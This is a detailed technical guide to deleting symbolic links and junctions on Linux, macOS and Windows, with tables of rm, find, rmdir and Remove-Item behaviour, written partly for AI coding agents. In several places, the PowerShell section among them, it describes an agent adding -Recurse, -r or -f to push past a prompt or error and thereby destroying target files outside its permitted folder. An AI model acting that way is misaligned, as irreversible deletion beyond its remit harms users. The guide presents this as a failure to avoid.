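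The two rows for Go show that a deletion program can stop recognizing junctions when it is rebuilt with a newer version of Go, even if nobody has edited its code. According to the Go 1.23 release notes, mount points, which include junctions, no longer count as symlinks. A user saw this change when testing junctions made by `mklink /J` on Windows 11, and posted the results in Golang Bridge's *Problem with Symbolic link in Go 1.23*. The setting `winsymlink=0` restores the old behavior.

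Creating a symlink on Windows requires administrator rights or developer mode, but creating a junction requires neither, as a user points out in Python's *Add os.junction & pathlib.Path.junction_to*. Some tools try to create a symlink and fall back to a junction if that fails, as *Utils\ReparsePoint.cs* does in the command-line tool for Aspire, a .NET development product. A cleanup script that checks only for symlinks could therefore pass its tests on a developer's machine but miss a junction on a colleague's.

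### Links in parent folders

The tests so far check only the last name in the path. If an earlier name is a link, their results are correct for the item the path leads to, but they don't show that the item is outside the expected folder.

Suppose an agent may change only the worktree `/work/task`, and the user asks it to delete `/work/task/data/tmp`. Nothing in the path looks suspicious, and `test -L` finds that `tmp` is not a link. But `data` is a symlink to `/srv/data`, which several projects share. To find the real location of `tmp`, the agent resolves the parent folder and then puts the last name back unresolved. On Linux:

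```
$ path=/work/task/data/tmp
$ parent=$(realpath -e -- "$(dirname -- "$path")")
$ echo "$parent/$(basename -- "$path")"
/srv/data/tmp
$ realpath -e /work/task
/work/task
```

`/srv/data/tmp` is outside `/work/task`, so the agent should stop. If the request had been to delete `/work/task/data`, the same steps would have printed `/work/task/data`, which is inside the worktree, so the agent could remove the link without touching `/srv/data`.

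Resolving the whole path, including the last name, can wrongly block a deletion or wrongly allow one. `/work/task/data` would resolve to `/srv/data`, so the agent would refuse to remove a link in its own folder. `/home/ana/latest` would resolve to `/work/task/output`, so the check would allow the agent to remove a link from someone's home folder.

In Python, the check looks like this:

```python
import os

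def real_location(path):
    parent, name = os.path.split(path)
    if name in ("", ".", ".."):
        raise ValueError("the path must end in a plain name")
    return os.path.join(os.path.realpath(parent, strict=True), name)

def is_inside(path, allowed):
    root = os.path.realpath(allowed, strict=True)
    place = real_location(path)
    return place != root and os.path.commonpath([root, place]) == root
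```

`split` returns an empty last component for a path that ends in a slash, so the function rejects such paths. The comparison with `root` stops the agent from deleting the permitted folder itself. On Windows, `realpath` has resolved junctions as well as symlinks since Python 3.8. `commonpath` raises an error there if the two paths are on different drives, and the agent should treat that error as meaning the path is outside the permitted folder.

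Comparing paths as plain text can make one folder appear to be inside another. For example, `/work/task-old` begins with `/work/task` but is a different folder. Python's documentation warns that the function `commonprefix` is not secure for this purpose because it compares one character at a time. For `/usr/lib` and `/usr/local/lib` it returns `/usr/l`, which isn't a parent of either path.

Paths that contain `..` ("go up one folder") cause a similar mistake. If `data` is a link to `/srv/data`, Linux resolves `/work/task/data/../tmp` to `/srv/tmp`, because it follows the link before going up. Python's `normpath` and `abspath` shorten the same path to `/work/task/tmp`, so an agent shouldn't run either function before this check. Python's developers left `..` alone in their newer path objects for this reason, according to a copy of the documentation hosted by Chromium.

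A relative path such as `tmp` omits its parent folders. The system looks for it in the current working folder. If an agent entered that folder through a link, the shell prompt may show only the link's path. `pwd -P` prints the folder's real path.

The check can still miss a bind mount, which a Linux administrator can use to make one folder's contents appear in a second place. Because a bind mount is not a link, `lstat` reports an ordinary folder and `realpath` leaves the path unchanged. Python's `ismount` can't reliably detect bind mounts within one file system either. The Linux command `findmnt -T /work/task/data/tmp` shows which mount a path belongs to. Agents often run in containers (isolated environments on a shared machine), where bind mounts commonly give them access to the user's real files.

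Even a correct result can be out of date by the time the deletion starts, because another program can replace a folder with a link after the check.

### What depends on the link

Removing only the link can also do harm. Many servers keep each version of a program in its own folder and use a symlink to mark the current one:

```
$ readlink /srv/app/current
releases/42
```

The service starts from `/srv/app/current/bin/server`. To publish version 43, an administrator changes the link and restarts the service. The Aspire code mentioned above sets up the same arrangement on a developer's computer, where a fixed public path leads to one version's folder.

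If an agent removes the `current` link as clutter, the service may keep running at first because it has already opened most of its files. It fails when it restarts or opens another file through the link, possibly days later, when nobody remembers the cleanup. An agent can also break the service by deleting "old releases" without first running `readlink` on `current`, because version 42 may be the oldest folder there and still be the one in use.

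Three searches find most of the programs that rely on a link:

- **Settings and scheduled jobs.** `grep -rF /srv/app/current /etc` searches the system's configuration files for the link's path, and `crontab -l` prints the current user's scheduled jobs. Start-up scripts and the project's own files need the same search.
- **Running programs.** `pgrep -af /srv/app/current` finds processes whose command line contains the path. `lsof +D /srv/app/releases/42` lists those with files open in the target folder. Searching the output of `lsof` for the link's path usually finds nothing, because the system records the resolved location of an open file.
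- **Other links.** On Linux, `find /srv -lname '*current*'` finds symlinks whose stored text contains the name. Someone may have built a chain in which `/srv/www` leads to `current`.

A match is good evidence that the link is in use, so the agent should tell the user what would break before it removes anything. Finding no match is much weaker evidence that the link is unused, because a program can assemble the path from pieces while it runs, and a monthly job may not be running now. People and scripts expect to find a link named `current`, so the agent should ask about it even if all three searches find nothing.

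If the agent deletes the link, it should first record the link's owner and stored text and, on Windows, whether the link is a symlink or a junction.

| Check | Question it answers | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| `lstat`, the `stat` command or `test -L` | Is the last name a symlink? | A slash at the end makes the test examine the target; bind mounts look like ordinary folders |
| `readlink` | What path does the link store? | Shows only the first step, and relative text depends on the link's folder |
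| `realpath` | Where does the whole path end up? | Its output no longer shows that the last name was a link |
| `find -type l` | Which symlinks are below this folder? | Misses unreadable folders; with `-L`, it misses working links |
| Reparse-point attribute or `dir /AL` | Could this Windows item be a link? | Some ordinary files have the attribute too |
| `LinkType` and `Target` | What kind of link is it, and where does it lead? | Empty for Microsoft Store app links; a target on a network drive can look local |
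| `fsutil reparsepoint query` | Which reparse tag does the item have? | Junctions and mounted volumes share a tag |
| Library test for symlinks | Does this language count the item as a symlink? | May miss junctions, depending on the language and version |
| Resolved parent plus the last name | Is the item inside the folder the agent may change? | Bind mounts, and changes after the check |
| Searches of settings, processes and links | Which programs visibly use the link? | Paths built at run time, jobs that aren't running, other computers |

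## Removing a symbolic link on Linux and macOS

If the path is a symlink and the user wants only the link gone, one short command removes it:

```
rm -- /Desk/reports-link
```

The command has no `-r`, `-f` or trailing slash. Adding only one of them does no damage, but adding both `-r` and the slash deletes the three files in `Reports`.

### Why plain `rm` spares the target

The system call `unlink` removes the last name in a path from its folder. The Linux manual page *unlink(2)* states, "If the name referred to a symbolic link, the link is removed." The equivalent standard, *unlink* in the POSIX Programmer's Manual, adds that the call must not affect any file or folder that the link names. `unlink` therefore also works on a dangling link.

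The `rm` command relies on this call. Under the current POSIX standard, The Open Group's *rm* (2024), `rm` first tests whether an item is a folder. A symlink to a folder does not count as one, so `rm` skips the steps for folders and removes the name. The `-r` option only changes how `rm` handles folders, so `rm -r link` also removes just the link. Blake (2005), in *rm fails to remove symbolic links to directories*, demonstrated this on Cygwin, a collection of Unix tools for Windows. When `bar` was a link to a folder `foo` containing one file, both `rm bar` and `rm -r bar` left `foo` intact.

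The `unlink` command passes a single path to the `unlink` system call. It has no recursive mode, so an accidental slash after the link's name produces an error message rather than deleting the target's contents.

Removing a link requires write and search permission on the folder that contains it, as Linuxize's *How to Remove a Symbolic Link (Symlink) in Linux* explains. Permissions on the target don't matter. In some shared folders, such as `/tmp`, only the link's owner, the folder's owner or the administrator can remove the link. Adding `-f` doesn't override these limits.

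### What a slash at the end changes

According to The Open Group's *General Concepts* (2024), the system doesn't follow a link only if the link is the last name in the path, the path doesn't end in a slash, and the call is one that acts on links themselves. `/Desk/reports-link` can therefore refer to the link, but with a slash at the end it refers to the target, `Reports`.

The standard's previous wording was less clear because it required the name before the slash to be "an existing directory". A defect report, Austin Group's *minor error in the pathname resolution*, asked whether a link to a directory should count, and under the 2024 text it does.

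Linux makes an exception to this rule when it removes a folder. When `rm -r /Desk/reports-link/` runs, `rm` first looks up the path, and Linux follows the link and reports a folder. `rm` deletes the three files inside, then calls the kernel (the core of the operating system) to remove the folder at the same path. This time Linux doesn't follow the link, so the call fails with "Not a directory" because a link is not a folder. The files are gone, but the folder and the link remain.

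FreeBSD and macOS follow the link at that last step too, so they also delete the folder and leave the link dangling. In this table, `link` is a symlink to a folder of three files:

| Command | System | Link | Folder | Three files | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rm link` | All | Gone | Remains | Remain | None |
| `rm link/` | All | Remains | Remains | Remain | "Is a directory" |
| `rm -r link/` | Linux with GNU `rm` | Remains | Remains, empty | Gone | "Not a directory" |
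| `rm -r link/` | FreeBSD, macOS | Remains, dangling | Gone | Gone | None |
| `rm -rf link/` | Linux with GNU `rm` | Remains | Remains, empty | Gone | None |
| `rm -rf link/` | FreeBSD, macOS | Remains, dangling | Gone | Gone | None |
| `rm -rf link/*` | All | Remains | Remains | Gone | None |
| `rmdir link/` | Linux with GNU `rmdir` | Remains | Remains | Remain | "Symbolic link not followed"; "Not a directory" up to version 8.32 |
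| `rmdir link/` | FreeBSD, macOS | Remains | Remains | Remain | "Directory not empty" |

The last row applies only if the folder contains files. If the folder is empty, `rmdir link/` deletes it on FreeBSD, according to Brady (2021) in a patch to GNU `rmdir`.

The clearest evidence for GNU `rm`, the version that comes with most Linux distributions, is Linuxize's guide, updated for Ubuntu 26.04. It warns that `rm -r` and `rm -rf` can empty the target folder but leave the folder and the link in place if the link's name ends with a slash. Dupree (2014) reported the same result for `rm -rf symlink/` but didn't name the system. Neither source covers BusyBox, which has its own `rm` and is often used in small containers.

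The evidence for macOS is older and more limited. Mitchell (2007) ran `rm -r tmp/test2/` on a Mac and lost the folder that `test2` pointed to. Apple replied that its `rm` is based on FreeBSD's source code, and a later commenter on the same report wrote that the two systems still behave alike. Mitchell's folder was empty, so the evidence that `rm` would also delete files inside the folder comes from a FreeBSD developer's analysis in that report and from Blake's Cygwin session, in which `rm -r bar/` deleted a folder containing a file. None of these tests was run on a recent macOS release, or on OpenBSD or NetBSD, which have their own versions of `rm`.

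The FreeBSD developer also ran a Linux copy of `rm` from 2002 on FreeBSD, and it removed the folder. So the outcome depends on the kernel as well as the program, and someone who installs GNU `rm` on a Mac would presumably get the Mac's result. The outcome can also change between versions of the same system. In tests posted to the same report, `rm -r tmp/test2/` removed only the link on Solaris 8 but removed the target folder on Solaris 10.

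### Why sources report different errors

Most of the disagreement comes from people running slightly different commands. In *Very weird problem with handling symbolic links*, Kovacs (2018) tried to remove a link by typing its name with a trailing slash. `rm` returned "Is a directory", and `rmdir` then returned "Not a directory".

Pádraig Brady, who maintains the GNU tools, traced the system calls in reply to a report to the GNU developers, *rm symboliclink/ # "Is a directory"* (Brick, 2014). He found that `rm link/` prints "Is a directory" without trying to delete anything. The kernel returns "Not a directory" when `rm -r` or `rmdir` tries to remove the folder. In the same thread, Eric Blake wrote that on Solaris only `rm -r link/` deletes the target and plain `rm link/` fails, correcting his previous message, which said that plain `rm` deletes it.

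The `unlink` command always fails on a path that ends in a slash, but the reported error message varies. Linuxize gives "Not a directory", while a user in *Working with symbolic links?*, a thread on the Manjaro Linux forum, got "No such file or directory". Linux returns the first message for other attempts to remove such a path. The second normally means that the path doesn't exist, and the posted session doesn't show why it appeared.

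Meyering (2006) changed GNU `rm` so that `-f` ignores "Not a directory" errors as well as missing files. The reasoning was that if part of a path isn't a folder, nothing can exist beyond it. That makes sense for `notes.txt/old`, but `rm -rf link/` triggers the same error after emptying the folder the link points to, and `rm` then reports success. Debian's *ignorable.sh*, a test included with version 9.7 of the GNU tools, still checks for this behavior.

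This silence has confused even careful users. In *Add tests for rm removing symlinks* (2018), developers of a JavaScript library that imitates shell commands discuss what `rm -rf linkToDir/` does. One comment says it removes "neither the link nor the target". The link and the folder do remain, but other comments make clear that the command deletes the folder's contents.

Some older accounts describe the command as harmless, and they may have been right at the time. According to a maintainer's reply quoted in a bug report, Gentoo (2003), early versions of GNU `rm` removed trailing slashes from paths, but `rm` stopped doing so in version 4.1.9 of the package that then contained it. That could be why Mitchell's comparison on an old Red Hat system "worked fine".

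The error messages can mislead an agent. The usual remedy for "Is a directory" is to add `-r`, but here that deletes the target's files. The next message, "Not a directory", wrongly suggests that nothing was deleted. If the agent then adds `-f`, the command succeeds. An agent that sees "Not a directory" from `rm -r` should leave the link in place and list the target's contents before it runs anything else.

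### The Rust version in Ubuntu

Ubuntu has replaced the GNU tools with uutils, a rewrite in the programming language Rust. The rewrite became the default in version 25.10, according to Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* (2026). Ubuntu 26.04 kept the GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm` because the Rust versions had flaws that arise when a path changes while a command is running, as Funk explains in *uutils coreutils CVEs* (2026). Ubuntu 26.10, released in October (Linuxiac, *Ubuntu 26.10 Released with GNOME 51, Linux Kernel 7.3, and Rust Coreutils*, 2026), uses the Rust `rm` after the uutils developers fixed those flaws, according to Holwerda's *Ubuntu 26.10 completes transition to Rust-based coreutils* (2026).

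The Rust version of `rm` behaves like GNU's when the link has no trailing slash. Debian's *test_rm.rs* for version 0.6.0 includes a test in which plain `rm` removes a link to a folder, but none of its tests uses a link with a trailing slash. The Rust `rm` leaves one slash on the path, so Linux would presumably resolve the link and `rm` would delete the files in the target folder, perhaps with a different message. An agent should treat `rm -r link/` as equally dangerous with the Rust version.

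An audit of the Rust tools found two related bugs in `rm`, both since fixed:

- `rm -rf ./` emptied the current folder and then printed "Invalid input", as OSV's *CVE-2026-35363* (2026) describes. `rm` is supposed to refuse to delete the current folder, but its check recognized `.` and missed `./`.
- A link could defeat the protection against deleting the whole file tree. GitLab's *CVE-2026-35349* (2026) gives the example of `/tmp/rootlink`, a link to `/`. The Rust `rm` compared the text of the path, which didn't look like `/`. GNU `rm` compares the folder's disk and inode number, so the spelling makes no difference.

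Ubuntu users can switch back to the GNU tools, so the release number doesn't determine which `rm` is installed. Running `rm --version` shows whether it is GNU or uutils.

### Where the slash comes from

People often add the slash without meaning to. *Trailing slashes*, a page in GNU's manual, calls this "rather common", because some shells add a slash when they complete the name of a link to a folder. In bash, the setting `mark-symlinked-directories` controls this. When it is on, users have to delete the added slash before removing the link. GNU `cp` and `mv` have a `--strip-trailing-slashes` option that ignores the slash, but `rm` doesn't.

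Agents don't press Tab, but they copy paths from users' messages and run code that joins paths. Python has one function that adds the slash and another that drops it:

```
>>> os.path.join("/Desk/reports-link", "")
'/Desk/reports-link/'
>>> str(pathlib.Path("/Desk/reports-link/"))
'/Desk/reports-link'
```

The same thing happens in a shell script that runs `rm -rf "$folder/$name"`. If `folder` is `/Desk/reports-link` and `name` is empty because an earlier step failed, the command becomes `rm -rf "/Desk/reports-link/"` and deletes all three files instead of one.

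Adding a dot after the slash, as in `rm -rf /Desk/reports-link/.`, makes the command fail without deleting anything, because POSIX requires `rm` to reject any path whose last component is `.` or `..`.

### Wildcards and `find`

In `rm -rf /Desk/reports-link/*`, the shell expands the wildcard before `rm` starts. `rm` receives three separate paths, such as `/Desk/reports-link/budget.txt`. The link is now in the middle of each path, where every system follows it, and `rm` correctly deletes the files it was given. Leaving out `-rf` doesn't help, since these are ordinary files. To see what a wildcard matches, an agent can print the list first:

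```
$ printf '%s\n' /Desk/reports-link/*
/Desk/reports-link/budget.txt
/Desk/reports-link/notes.txt
/Desk/reports-link/plan.txt
```

By default, `*` skips names that begin with a dot, so hidden files remain after the deletion. A folder that looks empty may still contain some.

`find` can delete what it matches, and small changes to the command decide whether it goes through links:

| Command | What it deletes |
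|---|---|
| `find /Desk -type l -delete` | Every symlink below `Desk`; the targets remain |
| `find /Desk -xtype l -delete` | Only links that lead nowhere (GNU `find` only) |
| `find /Desk/reports-link -type f -delete` | Nothing, because the starting point is a link |
| `find /Desk/reports-link/ -type f -delete` | The three files in `Reports` |
| `find -L /Desk -type f -delete` | With GNU `find`, every file below `Desk` and the three in `Reports` |

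Because of `-L`, the search in the last row leaves `Desk` and continues in `Reports`. If a link points to a single file instead, `find -L` tests the target and treats the link as an ordinary file, but `-delete` removes only the link.

Cleaning up broken links is a likely reason for an agent to use `-L`. Linuxize gives `find -L /path -type l` as the portable way to list them, and warns that the search can leave the starting folder. Adding `-delete` would make GNU `find` also remove broken links inside `Reports`, which the user may not have mentioned. Using `-xtype l` without `-L` avoids this. On FreeBSD and macOS, `find` doesn't allow `-L` with `-delete`, but it does allow `-L` with `-exec rm`, which would remove the same links.

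`-delete` must come last because `find` applies its tests from left to right. `find /Desk -delete -type l` deletes everything in `/Desk` without first checking whether each item is a link.

### The recommended command

For a path that comes from a user or another program, the command needs some protection:

```
link='/Desk/reports-link/'
link=${link%/}
[ -L "$link" ] && rm -- "$link"
```

The second line removes one slash from the end of the path. If the path ends in two slashes, one is left, so the `-L` test fails and nothing happens. The test also protects ordinary files, which plain `rm` would delete without warning.

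The quotation marks make the shell treat a name with spaces as one argument. Without them, the shell would split the path `/Desk/old reports` into two arguments, `/Desk/old` and `reports`, and `rm` might delete an unrelated file called `reports` in the current folder.

Two hyphens (`--`) mark the end of the options, so `rm` treats whatever follows as a name. This is useful for links whose names start with a hyphen, which The Open Group advises against. If a link is called `-rf`, the command `rm -rf` treats the name as options, deletes nothing and reports success. `rm -- -rf` removes the link. So does `rm ./-rf`, because the path no longer starts with a hyphen.

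The `-r` option is unnecessary because a link has no contents to delete. Omitting it is also safer, since plain `rm` won't delete a real folder if the agent has the wrong path.

People often add `-f` to avoid the prompt for write-protected files. The GNU source code skips the write-protection check for symlinks, and the Rust tests confirm that a link to a read-only file causes no prompt. POSIX `rm` prompts about write protection only when its input comes from a terminal, which is often not the case for an agent's commands. Here `-f` mainly hides mistakes. If the agent misspells the link's name, `rm -f` reports success but leaves the link in place.

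Some systems set `rm` to run `rm -i`, which prompts for confirmation before every deletion. The prompt includes the item's type, so for a link it says "remove symbolic link". If it says "descend into directory", the command is about to delete a folder's contents, and answering no prevents this.

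## Removing a junction or folder symlink on Windows

In the Windows command prompt, `rmdir` removes a junction or a folder symlink:

```
C:\>rmdir "C:\Desk\reports-junction"
```

Removing the link with `rmdir` in Command Prompt leaves `C:\Reports` and its three files alone. Using `del` on the link can delete the files, and so can `rmdir` in some old versions of PowerShell, where it runs a different command.

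### Why a folder link needs `rmdir`

Linux uses `unlink` for every symlink, but Windows has separate functions for removing files (`DeleteFile`) and folders (`RemoveDirectory`), and the right one depends on the link's type. A junction always counts as a folder, while a symlink has whichever type its creator chose. Hoover, a developer working on Wine (software that runs Windows programs on other systems), confirmed this rule for symlinks in a bug discussion.

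Programs written for Unix have to allow for this. Munro's *Make unlink() work for junction points on Windows* changed PostgreSQL's own `unlink` function to remove junctions with `rmdir`.

`RemoveDirectory` removes a junction without affecting its target, even if the target contains files, as Microsoft's *RemoveDirectoryW* confirms. It removes an ordinary folder only if the folder is empty. This makes `rmdir` without `/s` a good choice, because if the agent has the wrong path and it leads to an ordinary folder with files in it, the command fails with "The directory is not empty."

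The command that deletes a link depends on the link's type, even when a folder link points to a file. jpluimers (2016), in *Windows*, made several links to a single file. `del` removed the file symlink but failed on the folder symlink and the junction with "The directory name is invalid". `rd`, the short name for `rmdir`, then removed both. An agent should therefore choose the command from the label that `dir /AL` prints, using `del` for `<SYMLINK>` and `rd` for `<SYMLINKD>` or `<JUNCTION>`.

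In those tests `del` failed harmlessly because there was no folder behind the links. When a junction leads to a real folder, `del` deletes the files inside and leaves the junction in place, as jpluimers warns in criticizing posts that recommend it. Either `del C:\Desk\reports-junction` or `del C:\Desk\reports-junction\*` would delete `budget.txt`, `notes.txt` and `plan.txt`. The command normally asks for confirmation first, but `/q` skips this, and `/s` also deletes files in subfolders.

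`rmdir /s` deletes a folder and everything in it, but it is less dangerous on a link. The user who reported the CMake bug in *CMake "remove_directory" command is inconsistent on Windows* found that `rmdir /S /Q` removed only the junctions, not their targets. Still, like `-r` on Linux, `/s` is unnecessary for a link, and if the path is wrong and leads to a real folder, it deletes that folder and its contents.

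*How to Delete an NTFS Junction or Symbolic Link* recommends an extra step before `rmdir`. It describes a near-disaster after a Windows 10 upgrade, when `C:\Windows.old` contained junctions to the users' live profile folders. Its remedy is to run `fsutil reparsepoint delete`, which turns the link into an empty folder, and then `rmdir /s /q`. Microsoft's *FSCTL_DELETE_REPARSE_POINT IOCTL (winioctl.h)* confirms that deleting a reparse point doesn't delete the file or folder that carries it. But if the agent has the wrong path and the item is an ordinary folder, `fsutil` fails and `rmdir /s /q` deletes everything in it. Plain `rmdir` removes the link in one step without that risk.

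### When a program removes a link by accident

On Windows, `rmdir` succeeds on a link to a full folder, so programs can delete links that they would have kept on Linux. After deleting a file, Git removes the parent folders one at a time until it fails to remove one. On Unix, it fails when it reaches a symlink. The Git commit *mingw* explains that the Windows functions remove the link instead, so a rebase (which rewrites a project's history) could delete `.git/logs` if that was a symlink. The commit describes the target as removed, but Microsoft's description of `RemoveDirectory` implies that only the link was.

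Mackall (2009), in *[PATCH 0 of 1] avoid deleting symbolically linked directories on windows*, answered a message in which Henrik Stuart had described the same problem in Mercurial, another version-control system. Mercurial deleted the link and later created an ordinary folder with the same name. Stuart understandably expected users to be "very confused", since new files would then go into the ordinary folder instead of the link's target.

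### The same word in PowerShell

Microsoft's *Remove-Item* lists `rmdir`, `rd`, `del`, `erase`, `ri` and, on Windows, `rm` as PowerShell aliases for `Remove-Item`. So `del` and `rmdir` do the same thing in PowerShell, and options such as `/s` no longer work. An agent that types `rmdir /s /q` gets an error about an unexpected argument. The usual translation is `Remove-Item -Recurse -Force`, which deletes an ordinary folder and all its contents without asking.

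`Remove-Item` prompts for confirmation if a folder contains items and the user hasn't added `-Recurse`. According to Microsoft's documentation page, `-Confirm:$false` doesn't suppress this prompt, by design. The page doesn't mention junctions or symlinks, so it doesn't explain what happens when the folder is a link.

In 2014 the answer could be that the target lost its files. brianlow (2014), in *rmdir deletes children through junction*, posted a complete session from PowerShell 3.0:

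1. The user made a folder called `source`, a junction to it called `dest`, and a file, `source\hello.txt`.
2. The user ran `rmdir dest`. PowerShell warned that the item "has children" and that continuing would remove them all. The default answer was yes, and the user agreed.
3. The command failed. The error message identified `dest` as a junction and recommended the `Force` parameter.
4. The user ran `rmdir dest -force`, saw the same warning and agreed again.
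5. `source\hello.txt` no longer existed.

The warning about children appeared again in step 4, so the file had probably survived the first attempt. The user looked only for the file, so the session doesn't show whether `source` itself remained.

The warning was accurate but easy to misread. It included the path of the junction but not `source`, so "all children" could sound like entries that belonged to `dest`. People also saw the same question whenever they deleted an ordinary folder, and Microsoft's *Using the Remove-Item Cmdlet* presented it as a routine step. A folder listing might not have helped either, because PowerShell's listings at one time didn't show which folders were junctions, as Microsoft's *Viewing Junctions with ‘dir’* explains. The error in step 3 was probably the most misleading part. Someone who has just read that `dest` is a junction and that `-Force` will delete it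 has good reason to think that `-Force` deletes the junction.

An agent has another reason to add `-Recurse`. Its harness often runs commands with nobody present to answer a confirmation prompt, so the prompt makes the command fail or hang. `-Recurse` suppresses the prompt, and adding it can look like a routine fix to an agent trying to finish a task. An agent that sees a "has children" message should instead stop and check the item's `LinkType`.

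### What changed between PowerShell versions

The deletion in brianlow's session no longer happens on an up-to-date PC, but what happens instead differs between the two versions people now use.

| PowerShell version | `Remove-Item` on a junction | `Remove-Item` on a folder symlink |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Emptied the target, in a test on a folder containing the link | Emptied the target, in the same test |
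| 3.0 | Deleted the target's file, after a warning | Not tested in that session |
| 5.0 and 5.1 | Needs `-Force`; removes only the junction | Fails with an error; link and target remain |
| 7 | Removes only the junction | Removes only the link, though one user reported the 5.1 error |

The results for 2.0 come from a Japanese article, *NETでディレクトリを消すのがこんなに面倒なわけがない* (roughly, "Deleting a directory in .NET can't be this much trouble", 2019). It compared 2.0 with 5.1, which removed the junction correctly but stopped at the symlink.

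Tests of deleting links directly are consistent with this. In Mastacheata's question-and-answer thread, a user called Matt found that PowerShell 5 still prompted about children when given `-Force`, but that answering yes deleted only the junction. Mastacheata reported in 2017 that in version 5.1, `-Force` and `-Recurse` together removed a junction without a prompt. With a folder symlink, `-Force`, `-Recurse` and the two together all failed with an error saying that the link's tag didn't match the one in the request.

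That error protects the target, but the agent still can't remove the link and may be tempted to try a more forceful method. In *delete children directories in powershell including symlinks*, Alwandy got the same error while clearing out old files and traced it to issue 621 on PowerShell's public issue tracker. According to the thread, version 6 fixed it, though one user still saw the error in version 7.

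The Japanese article also says that issue 621 led PowerShell to stop deleting targets' files. That can't be the whole explanation for version 5.1, because developers don't port changes from the public PowerShell repository back to it. According to the user tests, Windows PowerShell stopped deleting these files somewhere between versions 3.0 and 5.0.

According to its source code, `Remove-Item` in PowerShell 7 treats a link to a folder much like a file. It removes the link without asking about the folder's children and ignores `-Recurse`. If PowerShell 7 does ask about children, the path is probably an ordinary folder.

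An agent can't assume it has PowerShell 7, even on a new computer. Microsoft's *Announcing PowerShell 7.6 (LTS) GA Release* (2026) introduced the current long-term version in March 2026, and version 7.7 followed on November 10. A week later Microsoft announced that Windows would include PowerShell 7 starting with the next Windows release. Until then users have to install it themselves. It doesn't replace version 5.1, and Microsoft's *Migrating from Windows PowerShell 5.1 to PowerShell 7* describes the two as designed to run side by side. The command `powershell` starts 5.1 and `pwsh` starts 7. `$PSVersionTable.PSVersion` shows which one is running.

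Microsoft has removed PowerShell 2.0 from Windows, and scripts that ask for it now run in 5.1, according to Microsoft's *PowerShell 2.0 removal from Windows*. This makes old scripts that delete links safer. Old servers may still run versions 3.0 or 4.0, and an agent shouldn't use `Remove-Item` on a junction in those versions.

### The .NET method

PowerShell can also call .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, directly:

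```
PS> [IO.Directory]::Delete('C:\Desk\reports-junction')
```

This avoids the differences between versions of `Remove-Item`. Matt found that it worked on a junction in PowerShell 5. For current .NET, the evidence is a test that GitHub's coding agent wrote in February 2026 (Copilot, 2026, *Fix Directory.Delete(path, recursive*). The test checks that deleting a junction directly removes it without following it. It was added as part of a fix for a fault in deleting folders that contain junctions.

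Called with only a path, the method fails on an ordinary folder that isn't empty, just as `rmdir` does. Adding `$true` as a second argument removes that protection by making the deletion recursive. The path should also be a full one, because .NET looks up relative paths from the process's working folder, which may not be the folder shown in PowerShell's prompt.

Another common suggestion is to run the command prompt's `rmdir` from PowerShell with `cmd /c rmdir`. This works for most paths, but unlike the .NET method, it can mishandle a path that contains `&`, because PowerShell drops the quotation marks around a path without spaces. Given `"C:\Desk\R&D"`, the command prompt treats the unquoted `&` as a separator between two commands and tries to remove `C:\Desk\R`.

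### File Explorer, then and now

In older versions of Windows, deleting a junction in File Explorer, the Windows file manager, could also delete its target. Microsoft's *How to create and manipulate NTFS junction points*, written for Windows 2000, told users never to delete a junction with Explorer or `del /s`, because both affected the target folder and everything below it. The programmer Hanselman wrote in *Windows Vista, Junctions and moving My Documents to another drive* that Explorer in Windows XP Service Pack 2 deleted what a junction pointed to, but noticed in 2006 that the Vista version didn't.

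One of Hanselman's readers described a loss of 20 gigabytes. A colleague who needed to free space on a server had forgotten about a junction, saw what looked like two large copies of the same data, and deleted one. Both disappeared. The reader doesn't say which tool the colleague used or whether the deleted folder was the junction or the real one, so the story is weak evidence about how Explorer handles junctions. But it shows how easily a link can be mistaken for a spare copy. Deleting the real folder would have lost the data on any version of Windows.

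For versions after XP, the evidence is a few individual tests:

- **Windows 7.** In a thread about the file manager Total Commander that Hurdet, in *Junction linked folder deleting*, began, a user called HolgerK sent a junction to the Recycle Bin and emptied it. The target folder still existed. HolgerK doesn't mention any files in it, so the test establishes only that the folder remained.
- **Windows 10.** In a forum for the file manager XYplorer, c0thirty, in *[DATA LOSS] Deleting junctions resulted in deletion of junction target contents*, deleted a junction in Explorer, both permanently and through the Recycle Bin. The target kept its contents each time. Despite the thread's title, this is a report of a safe deletion.

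Other file managers may use Explorer's delete method or their own. A Total Commander user, Hurdet, lost the files in a target folder on Windows XP when the "Use Explorer delete method" option was on, and turning it off seemed to solve the problem. XYplorer has a separate "Delete Junction" command. In *Delete Junction confusion*, XYplorer's developer wrote in August 2022 that the command appeared to do the same as plain Delete on modern Windows, but he kept it in case "the next Windows changes the rules again".

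### Recycling or moving a link

On old systems, moving a junction to the Recycle Bin could delay the loss of the target's contents instead of preventing it. In the Total Commander thread, a user explained that XP's Explorer first moved the junction into the bin and deleted the target's contents only when someone emptied it. By then, the person who deleted the junction might have checked the target and found it intact.

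Microsoft's *Explorer.exe Still Shows Files on a Mounted Volume After Being Deleted* confirms a similar fault with mounted volumes in Windows 2000. After a user deleted the folder where a volume was mounted, the files still appeared under the volume's drive letter, which suggested that only the link was gone. Emptying the Recycle Bin then permanently deleted the files. If the bin was off or too small, Windows deleted them immediately.

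The tests on Windows 7 and 10 didn't reproduce this with junctions. Still, an agent gains almost nothing by recycling a link, because it can recreate one from the stored path. It could also trigger Explorer's behavior without opening a window by calling the Windows function `SHFileOperation`, which the Japanese article says does the same thing as deleting in Explorer.

Moving a junction is riskier than deleting it, at least in Explorer. In *beware the junctions*, jimspoon, who expected to move only the junction, reports that the target's contents went into a new, ordinary folder at the destination, while the junction stayed in place and led to an empty folder. jimspoon doesn't name the Windows version or the program. c0thirty reports the same result from cutting and pasting a junction in Explorer on Windows 10, so jimspoon probably didn't make a mistake. Neither report mentions Windows 11.

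No files are lost at that point, but the next step can destroy them. Suppose a user moves `reports-junction` into a folder called `To delete` and asks an agent to clear it out. `reports-junction` is now an ordinary folder holding the only copies of `budget.txt`, `notes.txt` and `plan.txt`, though it looks like a link. An agent should check items in such a folder again, even if the user has just described one of them as a link.

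To put a junction somewhere else, it is safer to make a new one and remove the old one. In the command prompt:

```
C:\>mklink /J "C:\Archive\reports-junction" "C:\Reports"
C:\>rmdir "C:\Desk\reports-junction"
```

### Commands and their effects

In this table, `link` is the path of the link itself, and each folder link points to a folder that contains files.

| Command or action | Object | Effect |
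|---|---|---|
| `rmdir link` in the command prompt | Junction or folder symlink | Removes only the link |
| `rmdir /s /q link` in the command prompt | Junction or folder symlink | Removes only the link, but would delete an ordinary folder and its contents |
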